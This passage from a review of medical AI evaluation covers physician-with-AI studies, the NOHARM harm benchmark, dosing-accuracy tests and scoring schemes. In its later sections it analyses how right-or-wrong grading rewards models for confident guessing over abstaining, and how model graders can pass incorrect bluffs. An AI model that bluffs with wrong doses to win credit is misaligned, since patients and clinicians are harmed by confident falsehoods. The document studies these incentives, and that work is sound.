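Wu and colleagues then ran a randomized study with 101 physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The same grader marked all 606 plans.

The physicians' plans scored higher with AI assistance than with conventional references, but many AI systems scored higher alone than the physicians did with AI. One reason is that the physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

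Many of the physicians hardly used the model. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages was not associated with a higher score.

The calculation about combined plans is less impressive than it sounds, because merging two lists of recommendations can only raise recall. It does show that the specialists rated GPT-5.4's extra suggestions as mostly good, since otherwise lower precision would have reduced the score. It doesn't show whether the physicians missed these suggestions, thought them unnecessary, or meant to follow them without writing them down. The study compared written plans with a list, and no patient received the care they described.

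### Implied actions and fuller answers

The most serious doubt about the omission figures concerns how the grader treated unwritten steps. Wu and colleagues themselves found it very strict, often marking an action as omitted when the plan implied it. For example, a plan that sends a patient with chest pain to the emergency department arguably implies an ECG, but a strict grader would count the ECG as omitted. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which models and doctors may not treat as part of answering a colleague's question, even though the instructions asked for them.

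Suppose the short plan in the urinary infection example had ended with "the usual advice about when to come back". If the grader counts this as giving the warning signs, the plan's F1 rises from 0.36 to 0.89 and it no longer has a severe error. Otherwise, the F1 stays at 0.36 and the severe error remains.

Wu and colleagues argue that comparisons between systems still hold under a strict grader because it lowers every score alike. This requires all systems to leave about as much unsaid, since a terse model loses more than a wordy one even when both would recommend the same plan. They argue more convincingly that the error may lie less with the model than with a clinician who blindly follows its plan as if it were complete. Whether an implied action is really missing then depends on the reader, since a cardiologist will add an unmentioned ECG but a patient at home can't be expected to.

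Apart from the grader, the formula itself favours fuller answers. Adding actions to a plan raises its F1 whenever the appropriate share of their weight is more than half the plan's current F1. At an F1 of 0.6, additions raise the score if more than 30% of their weight is appropriate, even if the rest is harmful. When it is unclear whether an action belongs in the plan, including it will therefore usually raise the score. The separate count of severe errors gives some protection, because a dangerous addition can still cause the case to be counted as severely harmful.

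NOHARM also understates the downsides of extra recommendations. An unnecessary scan costs money and takes a slot from someone else, but the physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, and many wasteful actions ended up in the uncertain range.

Wu and colleagues tested whether length distorts the results. They asked for plans of about 200 words, plans of about 500 words, and plans with no length instruction. A penalty for length left the ranking almost unchanged, but they made that comparison on the plans requested at about 200 words, where lengths would vary least. ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which hosts the public version of NOHARM, likewise tests each model at several lengths.

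In an experiment from the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues changed the instructions to make two models less selective in what they recommended. The safety score rose for GPT-5, which had been the more selective of the two, but fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that fuller answers improve safety only up to a point, though a cautious model may be well below that point.

There is also a good case for weighing omissions heavily. A doctor who asks for a second opinion wants to hear about any test that was missed, and she can dismiss irrelevant suggestions in seconds. The case is weaker when the reader can't tell which items on a long list matter.

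### Physicians reading without a list

Physicians who rate answers without a fixed list can object to anything in them. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* to test four free chatbots in late 2024. They entered 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", and collected 888 answers. Fifteen physicians, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, rated the answers acceptable or problematic and tagged the problems.

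The physicians found 21.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers problematic, and 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama. They tagged 5% of Claude's answers as unsafe, compared with about 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama. Between 18% and 22% of each chatbot's answers lacked important information. The most common problem was failing to ask a necessary question, such as whether a woman with bleeding had already gone through menopause. These models are two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the kinds of error are still useful to know.

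Some answers gave dangerous advice. Several recommended giving water to young infants, which can kill them, and one told parents to take playdough out of a child's ear with tweezers. Other answers were dangerous because of what they omitted. An answer about a suicidal child never mentioned the emergency room, and one about swollen glands in the neck didn't mention cancer.

Draelos and colleagues define "unsafe" more narrowly than NOHARM does, as an element of the answer that could harm a patient who acted on it. They tag missing information separately, but an answer can have both tags, so the two rates can't be added together. The unsafe rate is still closer to a measure of errors of commission. It differed clearly between chatbots, while the rate of missing information did not differ significantly. In NOHARM, by contrast, better systems stand out largely because they leave out less.

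The study's main weakness is that only one physician rated the answers to each question, so readers can't tell whether an answer rated unsafe was dangerous or the rater was strict. The study has no equivalent of NOHARM's unanimity rule. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable, because the same physician rated all four answers to a question. Draelos and colleagues suggest that physicians' own rate of unsafe answers is probably far below 5%, but they didn't measure it.

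Open review also avoids a weakness that Draelos and colleagues point out in HealthBench. HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only where a clinician foresaw it, but there are almost endless ways to give bad advice. NOHARM's lists are longer, but the same objection applies to them.

### Which kind of error does more harm?

Errors of omission and commission are harder to tell apart than the percentages suggest. When someone asked how to lower blood pressure quickly, Gemini recommended eating more potassium-rich foods. This is reasonable advice for many people but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. An evaluator could fairly call it either a harmful recommendation or a missing warning.

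Some rubrics do not count omissions as safety problems. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) has a "medical safety" item that covers only harmful statements, such as calling an abnormal value normal, while its items for accuracy, grounding and usefulness cover omissions. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, so they would not be safety problems under that definition.

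Even so, studies that count both kinds of error tend to find more omissions. In the eye-care study, omission was the most common harm, but it made up only 44.5% of the harmful answers from single models. When several models deliberated on a joint answer, few answers were harmful, and 60.4% of those were omissions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, found an average of 1.45 omissions per record for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for a DeepSeek model, compared with 0.68 for physicians. Inaccuracies were less common than omissions in all three groups, and the rate of fabrications did not differ significantly between groups.

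*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark devoted to omissions, scores omission harm from 0 to 4 and commission harm separately from 0 to 3. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission but 1.13 for omission, a worse omission score than those of DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro. Mistral Large scored lower than GPT-5.2 for omission (0.86) but higher for commission (0.61). A single safety score would hide this difference, and which of the two models is safer depends on how likely the reader is to notice a gap or a mistake.

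The number of errors is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, OpenAI's o3 made 17 errors, 11 of them harmful, while Mistral Large made 114, 37 of them harmful. o3 made fewer harmful errors overall, but each of its errors was about twice as likely to be harmful.

Evidence from real clinics is a reason to measure harmful recommendations as well as omissions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 visits to Kenyan primary care clinics in 2024, where a model commented on clinicians' notes. In 118 visits (8.0%), the clinician's first notes contained a risk that the final version fully removed. But reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), and more than half of those recommendations (67) appeared in the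 final notes. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study, by contrast, often passed over good suggestions. A clinician may order a test that the model left out, but a wrong drug in the notes can reach the patient unless someone notices it.

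## How often are the doses and other numbers in model answers wrong?

No single error rate fits all the tests. Since 2025, researchers have compared models' doses, intervals and thresholds with guidelines, drug labels and expert consensus, and the share of answers that matched runs from about a quarter to nearly all. Models do best when the prompt contains the rule and every fact they need to apply it. They do much worse when they have to work out a dose for an unusual patient, or when the question leaves something out. (The harm rates of Wu and colleagues cover whole treatment plans, so they don't show how often a number was at fault.)

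### Antibiotic doses for failing kidneys

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. One was a 25-year-old woman who had passed no urine for a day. The others were an 11-year-old boy and a 2-year-old girl, both on a machine that filters the blood continuously. The drug was cefepime for the woman and the boy, and meropenem for the girl. Too low a dose may not cure the infection, and too much cefepime can harm the nervous system.

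Each prompt included the patient's weight, other clinical details and, for the two children, the machine's settings. The task was to propose a regimen that would always keep the drug's blood level above the concentration that stops the bacteria from growing, and above four times that concentration. Six investigators entered the same prompts between July and September 2025, when the free versions included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

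The investigators reviewed the literature separately and agreed on a reference answer to each case before they asked the chatbots. They also compared the answers with LexiComp, a drug reference that hospitals use. An answer was concordant if it gave the same dose, interval and infusion time, and partly concordant if only the daily total matched.

| Tool | Concordance with the literature | Concordance with LexiComp | Average variation in daily dose on repeats | Answers that acknowledged uncertainty |
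|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% | 9 of 18 |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% | 1 of 18 |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% | 18 of 18 |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% | 6 of 18 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% | 6 of 18 |

Claude's figure drops from 69.3% to 27.7% when the standard changes, so any error rate here depends partly on whose dose is treated as correct. Good evidence on dosing for such patients is scarce, and experts often recommend a range. Gemini did badly against both standards.

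The variation column shows how much a tool's daily doses differed over three runs by the same investigator, as a percentage of the lowest dose, so it doesn't depend on a standard. ChatGPT's 469% means its highest daily dose was, on average, nearly six times its lowest. The largest variation in the study was 1,000%, where the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine, a dose that Hambrick and colleagues consider potentially toxic.

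Features that make an answer look careful were a poor guide to whether its dose was right. ChatGPT supported 15 of its 18 answers with equations for how the body handles a drug, while OpenEvidence never used one. Claude always acknowledged uncertainty and Copilot almost never did, yet their answers matched the literature equally often. Of the 108 answers, 106 recommended measuring the drug's level in the blood. A grading scheme that gave a point for mentioning monitoring would have given it to nearly all of them, including those with the wrong dose.

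Hambrick and colleagues also report that Gemini invented a third of its sources and Claude about a sixth, but these fractions come from very few answers. Claude cited sources in six answers, and one failed the check. The investigators could check only three of Gemini's answers, and one failed. OpenEvidence cited real and relevant sources every time.

Three cases are too few to estimate a general error rate, and the investigators chose cases of increasing difficulty. The elevenfold difference is still hard to excuse, because expert opinions don't differ by that much.

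### Why numbers fail differently from prose

One of Claude's answers about the 2-year-old began a calculation correctly but then went wrong. The girl weighs 10 kg and has a body surface area of 0.3 m². The prompt gave the machine's flow as 8,000 mL per hour for a standard body of 1.73 m², and Claude correctly scaled this to about 1,390 mL per hour. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day as a continuous infusion, and wrongly stated that this equals 13 to 17 mg per kg per hour.

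For a 10 kg child, Claude's daily figure of 320 to 400 mg is 32 to 40 mg per kg per day, or 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kg per hour. Its hourly figure was ten times that. The investigators' own answer was 80 to 120 mg per kg per day. A nurse who set the pump by Claude's daily figure would give at most half the investigators' dose. One who used the hourly figure would give 312 to 408 mg per kg per day, at least two and a half times their dose. A hurried reader might miss both errors.

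Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* points out that most variation between answers is only in the wording, but a single token can also change the meaning and steer the words that follow. Words can often be swapped with little effect on care, as with "soon" and "promptly", but changing a digit changes the dose, and a wrong digit fits the grammar as well as the right one. The right number also depends on the unit, the interval and sometimes the formulation, as with the two kinds of nitrofurantoin, so an answer can be wrong even when the digits are right.

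*Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker example from intensive care. One model recommended 250 mL of highly concentrated saline for a patient with raised pressure inside the skull. The usual dose is 30 mL, and changing that one number would have corrected the recommendation.

That study dates from late 2023, and its models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2) are now outdated. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed each model's drug regimens for seven test cases, with an eighth case used as the example in the prompt. They reported a life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of their GPT-4 reviews and 57.1% of their Claude-2 reviews. These are shares of 49 reviews per model, so they also reflect disagreement among the pharmacists. GPT-4's 8 flags fell on three regimens, which would have drawn 21 flags if all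 seven pharmacists had flagged each one.

Older models were also weak at adjusting doses for kidney function. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, gave four chatbots the medication lists of 100 real geriatric patients in October 2024. For three of the four, answer quality fell and the potential for harm rose as kidney function declined. The correlations with quality were modest (−0.22 to −0.36), and only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function. The quality score also includes points for references and completeness, so it is not a dose error rate.

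### Newer models on intervals, thresholds and painkillers

More recent models still get intervals wrong. In March 2026, Willson, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 on 25 invented patients who take anti-clotting drugs and need a spinal injection or another nerve block. They asked the models how long before the procedure to stop the drug and when to restart it. If the gap is too short, bleeding around the spinal cord can cause permanent damage, and if it is too long, the patient may have a clot or a stroke. They compared the answers with a 2025 American guideline, in which the interval depends on the drug, the dose, kidney function and the procedure.

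ChatGPT matched the guideline in 64% of answers and Gemini in 62%. ChatGPT's interval was too short in 20% of answers and never too long, and it gave no time in 16%. Gemini's interval was too short in 12% and too long in 22%, and it gave no time in 4%. The difference in short intervals could be due to chance, since it is 10 answers against 6 out of 50. Willson and colleagues required an exact match, so an interval a few hours short counted the same as one that was days short.

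Models can get doses wrong even for over-the-counter painkillers, whose limits are printed on the packet. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The right answer to each is yes, no, or that the question doesn't give enough information to decide. When a user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day, GPT-4o-mini approved because the total stays within the 4,000 mg daily limit, even though each dose is twice the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

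The eight models answered 44.8% to 62.2% of the questions correctly, and approved 14.0% to 60.5% of the doses that break the rules. Always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%. Five of the models are small open models, but GPT-5.6-terra, the newest, got only 54.8% right. It was less dangerous than that score suggests, because it approved only 14.9% of the prohibited doses. It rejected 48.2%, and for most of the others it answered that it lacked information, which was unnecessary and unhelpful but didn't tell anyone to take the drug.

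The answer key also follows the strict limit on the US product label, which caps Extra Strength Tylenol at 3,000 mg a day. The general daily maximum for acetaminophen is 4,000 mg, so a model that applied it would approve some doses above the key's limit.

Two other studies found high accuracy, under easier conditions. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek R1 on the records of 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease, asking which protective drugs were missing. For SGLT2 inhibitors and finerenone, the models found 97% to 100% of the omissions. But the prompt stated the main thresholds for both, and the researchers did not score doses. The result shows that models can apply thresholds they are given, but it doesn't test whether they remember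 them.

The models disagreed about starting a third type of drug, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, in patients with an eGFR below 15. The prompt gave no kidney-function limit for these drugs, and the guideline makes no recommendation about starting them in these patients. Grok followed the researchers' own rule in 85% of such cases and Gemini in 10%. Yeh and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as a safety failure. They also counted false statements about drugs in the models' reasoning, and found them in none of GPT-5.4's cases but in 18 of DeepSeek R1's cases.

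*How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 26 yes-or-no statements drawn from a dental guideline on deep decay and exposed tooth pulp. All four had high accuracy. Each statement already contains the rule, so the model only has to recognise it. The painkiller questions also call for a yes or no, but there the model must supply the limit, add up earlier doses and detect when the user has left out the time of the last one.

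### The same question asked again

If a model gives two very different doses for the same patient, at least one is probably wrong, so repeating a question can expose errors without a reference standard. This method is less informative when several treatments are acceptable, because a different answer may be harmless.

When models are asked the same question again, their broad recommendations change as well as their doses. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a 2025 study in which researchers asked six models four difficult questions about hospital patients, five times each. The models often contradicted their earlier answers. OpenEvidence was the most consistent, as it was on antibiotic doses.

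*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 107 real cases of cancers such as those of the bile duct and pancreas. Four models each answered every case four times, choosing between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. Later answers differed from the first 12.8% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for the older GPT-4o, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in between.

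When Jo and colleagues scored each model's first answer, agreement with the hospital's cancer team ranged from 48.6% to 72.9%. When they scored each model's most common answer, agreement ranged from 66.3% to 74.5%, and a different model ranked first. The second range is probably slightly inflated because it excludes cases where a model had no single most common answer. Still, a ranking based on one run per case may depend a good deal on chance.

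Other cancer studies also found inconsistent answers. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, three runs agreed completely in 61 of 90 combinations of case and guideline. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of mostly older models, cites one study where only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent, though it also cites another where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 100%.

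Some of the variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Yeh and colleagues set it to 0, the least random value, but answers still differed across three runs. All three runs agreed in 89% of cases for Grok 4.1 Fast, 82% for GPT-5.4 and 60% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers attributed the remaining variation to how providers' servers process requests. Providers can also change the model itself. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* describes a test in which the investigators fixed the prompt and the temperature but could not see exactly which version of GPT-5 was answering.

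Many reports of stable results compare average scores, which can stay the same even when the doses in the answers change. Barbonus and colleagues, for example, found no significant change in overall scores after eight days. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* notes this limitation in its own results, where three runs had similar overall scores but 3% to 5% of the individual classifications differed between any two runs.

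Agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right, either. In the painkiller test, GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent of the eight models, giving its most common answer in 93.6% of runs, but it was right on 54.8% of questions.

*Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* recommends repeating high-risk questions at least three to five times to distinguish a tendency from a one-off failure. Even five runs can miss a rare error. If a model gives a dangerous dose one time in ten, there is only a 41% chance that it will appear at least once in five runs.

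### Looking up, calculating and copying

Retrieval means searching a set of documents and adding the relevant text to the prompt. Early studies found modest gains. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* reports that guideline text raised Claude-2's accuracy from 86% to 89%. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, retrieval raised the average correctness rating of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, from 3.80 to 4.23, but the difference could be due to chance.

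OpenEvidence's results on antibiotic doses are the strongest support for using medical sources, though Hambrick and colleagues did not test the same model with and without them. A model can still take the wrong number from the right paper. Perplexity's sources were also real and relevant, but its daily doses varied far more than OpenEvidence's.

Kousar and colleagues did make the direct comparison. They added a sheet of facts from the drug labels, a checklist that told the model to look for earlier doses, timing and missing information, or both. The results for GPT-5.6-terra were:

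| Added to the question | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Undecidable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Label facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

The label facts raised accuracy by 12 points but did not reduce approvals of prohibited doses. They also made the model more likely to decide when it lacked the information to do so. The checklist cut false approvals by almost two-thirds but also caused many unnecessary refusals to decide. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, which is worse than always answering "yes". Which version is best depends on how much worse it is to approve an overdose than to send someone asking about a safe dose to a pharmacist.

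Giving a model a calculator can prevent arithmetic errors. In MedCalc-Bench, a test built on 55 medical formulas and scores, a model must read a patient's note and compute a result. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports a best score of 34.8% with plain prompting, and 61% to 74% for systems with specialised training, tools or the ability to run code. It argues that the plain version mostly tests memory for formulas and decimal arithmetic, which no doctor does by hand. That criticism is fair, but many people who ask a chatbot for a dose never give it a calculator.

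*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that models also take the wrong values from the note or choose the wrong rule, which a calculator can't correct. It adds that many of the benchmark's original answers were wrong or ambiguous, so some of the recorded errors came from the benchmark rather than the models. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) tested 23 models on vaguer requests, where they had to find the patient's data in a record system and use the tools provided. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, got 33.92% of the calculations right, and models sometimes didn't use the tools at all.

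In *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), the model sees a guideline with numbered lines and replies only with the numbers of the lines that answer the question. An ordinary program then prints those lines word for word, so the model never writes a dose itself and can't mistype one. On 96 questions about acute hospital care, this method recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% when the model copied out sentences on its own. The answers were also longer, at 109 words against 45.

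That test suits the method because the researchers built the reference answers from guideline lines. On cancer guidelines, where clinicians wrote the reference answers freely, the method recovered only 57% of the words, though much of the drop may come from different phrasing. The clinicians' review is better evidence because they compared the answers directly with the guidelines. They judged 62.5% of the answers about right and found extra material in 29%, minor omissions in 8% and no major omissions.

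Four of the 96 answers were irrelevant to the question, which is the main danger of a method that copies lines exactly but can choose the wrong ones. Ive and colleagues also tried asking for the smallest set of sentences that would be safe. These answers were shorter, but 16.7% had a major omission. For the woman with a creatinine clearance of 25, a system could copy the line with nitrofurantoin's dose exactly and omit the line with the kidney limit.

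## Can a scoring scheme give a wrong but specific answer more points than a cautious one?

Yes, it can. In the earlier urinary infection example, the answer with the wrong drug easily outscored the vague one on the presence rubric. That could be due to the points chosen for one small rubric, so we should work out in general when a scheme favours a guess.

### The expected score of a guess

Suppose a model can either state a dose or leave it out. Stating a dose earns *a* points for presence and *b* more if the dose is right. If it is wrong and the marker notices, the answer loses *c* points. The dose is right with probability *p*, and the marker notices a wrong one with probability *d*. Leaving the dose out scores 0. The expected score of stating a dose, meaning its average over many such answers, is

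$$E = a + pb - (1-p)dc$$

and a guess pays when *p* is greater than

$$p^* = \frac{dc - a}{b + dc}$$

For example, if *a* = 3, *b* = 4, *c* = 6 and *d* = 0.5, the expected score is 3 + 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 7*p*. This is never negative, so guessing never loses points on average, even if the model has no information about the dose. A wrong dose scores 3 if the marker misses the error and −3 if the marker catches it, so half of all wrong doses score higher than the cautious answer.

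If the scheme gives no presence credit (*a* = 0) and the marker catches every error (*d* = 1), the expected score becomes 10*p* − 6. Guessing then gains points on average only when the dose is more than 60% likely to be right.

| Scheme (all numbers illustrative) | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Guessing pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence credit, half of errors caught | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
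| Presence credit, all errors caught | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.30 |
| No presence credit, half of errors caught | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| No presence credit, all errors caught | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| No presence credit, no penalty | 0 | 4 | 0 | any | 0 |

Either change alone leaves the threshold well below 0.6. The last row matters most for rubric writers. Even if every criterion tests correctness, so that a wrong dose earns no points, the model has no reason to hold back when unsure unless wrong answers are penalized.

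Whether 60% is a sensible threshold depends on how much certainty a dose needs, and the size of the penalty sets that threshold. In the test by Willson and colleagues on anti-clotting drugs, about 76% of ChatGPT 5.3's intervals and 65% of Gemini 3.1's matched the guideline, so both models would gain by answering every question under the strict scheme. A hospital that wanted at least 80% certainty would have to raise the penalty from 6 to 16, and both models would then lose by answering every question.

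### Where published schemes leak credit

Presence criteria, which award points for mentioning something, are the most obvious way a scoring scheme can favour a wrong but specific answer over a cautious one. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative rubric for a question about what to do for chest pain. An answer earns 2 points if it advises immediate emergency evaluation, 2 if it "mentions calling emergency services" and 1 if it "mentions red-flag symptoms". The only item about drugs is "avoids providing unsafe medication instructions", at −2 points.

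That last item presumably means that answers with unsafe instructions lose 2 points. If so, an answer that meets the other three criteria but adds a dangerous dose of a heart drug scores 3 out of 5, while one that says only "go to the emergency department now" scores 2. But the rubric adds up the points for every criterion an answer satisfies, so a judge that took the wording literally would deduct 2 points from answers that avoid unsafe instructions. The dangerous answer would then score 5. The rubric only illustrates a data format, but it shows how easily an item with negative points can penalize the wrong answers.

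NOHARM, the harm benchmark described earlier, has a subtler version of this problem. Wu and colleagues give half credit when a plan names the right drug with a different dose or duration. A plan that names the drug without a dose would presumably get half credit too. If so, a wrong dose scores the same as no dose and the right dose scores twice as much, so guessing can only help a model's score, unless the wrong dose matches an action the specialists listed as harmful.

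A wrong answer also keeps undeserved points when the rubric has no criterion for the error, which can happen in both HealthBench and NOHARM. In the formula, *d* is 0 for such errors. A general item, like the one for unsafe medication instructions, covers mistakes that nobody predicted. But the rubric then doesn't state the relevant fact, so the judge has to know that the dose is unsafe or look it up.

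Finally, a wrong but specific answer can gain points when markers don't check the number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) caution in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models used as graders may occasionally mark incorrect bluffs as correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that model judges worsen an existing bias towards confident answers. Rating scales are the most exposed to this problem, since the six used by Guo and colleagues came with no list of correct doses.

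Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. If each of three raters catches half of the wrong doses, their mean score still includes only half the penalty, on average. If any one rater's objection triggered the full penalty, 87.5% of the errors would receive it, provided the raters miss errors independently. They may not, because an obscure dose limit for kidney patients is easy for everyone to miss.

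### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, make the general argument. A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice if a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. A guess's expected score is its probability of being right, which is above 0 for at least one possible answer, while abstaining scores 0. This is the formula above with *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.

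They then looked at how ten popular benchmarks, none of them specifically medical, treat "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate answers from 1 to 10, much as some medical evaluations do. Its scale may put "I don't know" below a "fair" answer that contains a hallucination.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

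The 2025 paper's remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer from a set of documents, uses a penalty of 4, which puts the target at 80%.

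In the *Nature* paper, researchers tested whether such scoring would favour a more careful system. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple safeguard, which made the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under plain accuracy, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the researchers instead deducted a point for each error, without telling the model, the safeguard raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

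### Replies to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that no incentive can solve the problem. In their view, a language model only continues patterns in text and has no internal sign that it has run out of facts, so it can't tell when to abstain. They recommend an external system that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that their system prevented every false answer in their tests.

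At least one language model has a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and found that its error rate fell steeply as confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across confidence bands. Low confidence also predicted when the model declined to answer. But without an instruction to be stricter, it tended to decline only when its confidence fell below about 39%, which is much too low a threshold for advice on a drug dose.

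Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument about external checks is stronger, at least for medicine, because software can look up most doses in a label or guideline. But the scoring still matters because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails to find the answer.

The incentive argument does not treat grading as the only cause of hallucinations. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause them. The 2025 paper traces their origin to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Facts that appear only once in that text have no pattern to learn, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. The adult dose of a common antibiotic appears in thousands of documents, but the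 dose for a 2-year-old on a blood-filtering machine probably appears in very few, which would make errors more likely.

A more practical objection is that models don't respond properly to penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty step by step. The models' reported confidence barely changed, which was right, since the questions were the same. But the models kept answering even when their own confidence was too low to justify it, and their scores on hard questions turned sharply negative. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models "penalty-blind" for the same reason, although the models in the *Nature* test did abstain more as the target rose. This is an objection to stating the penalty in a prompt and relying on models to adjust their answers. An evaluator can still deduct points afterwards, as *Why RAGs Hallucinate* does without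 telling the systems.

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects on commercial grounds that a chatbot which answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions would be unpleasant to use. That is plausible for general chat. But when a doctor asks about a dose, the model can give a partial answer by naming the drug, admitting that it is unsure of the dose and suggesting that the doctor check the label.

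Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme sorts answers only into right, wrong and "I don't know". This limit matters more here because a treatment plan makes many claims at once, and some mistakes are much worse than others. One response is to apply the argument to each claim separately, as the formula above does for the dose.

### The case for rewarding a guess

Leaving the dose out often does harm, but the formula gives it 0, as if it were harmless. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. A scheme that makes models too cautious could hurt more patients than the guesses it prevents would have.

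The formula can include a penalty for leaving out the dose. If the penalty is 2 points, the threshold in the strict scheme drops from 0.6 to 0.4. The right penalty depends on the reader. A family doctor with a drug reference open can look up a missing dose in a minute or so. For a nurse in a remote clinic, without a reference or a pharmacist to call, a dose that is probably right may be much better than none, unless a mistake with that drug can kill.

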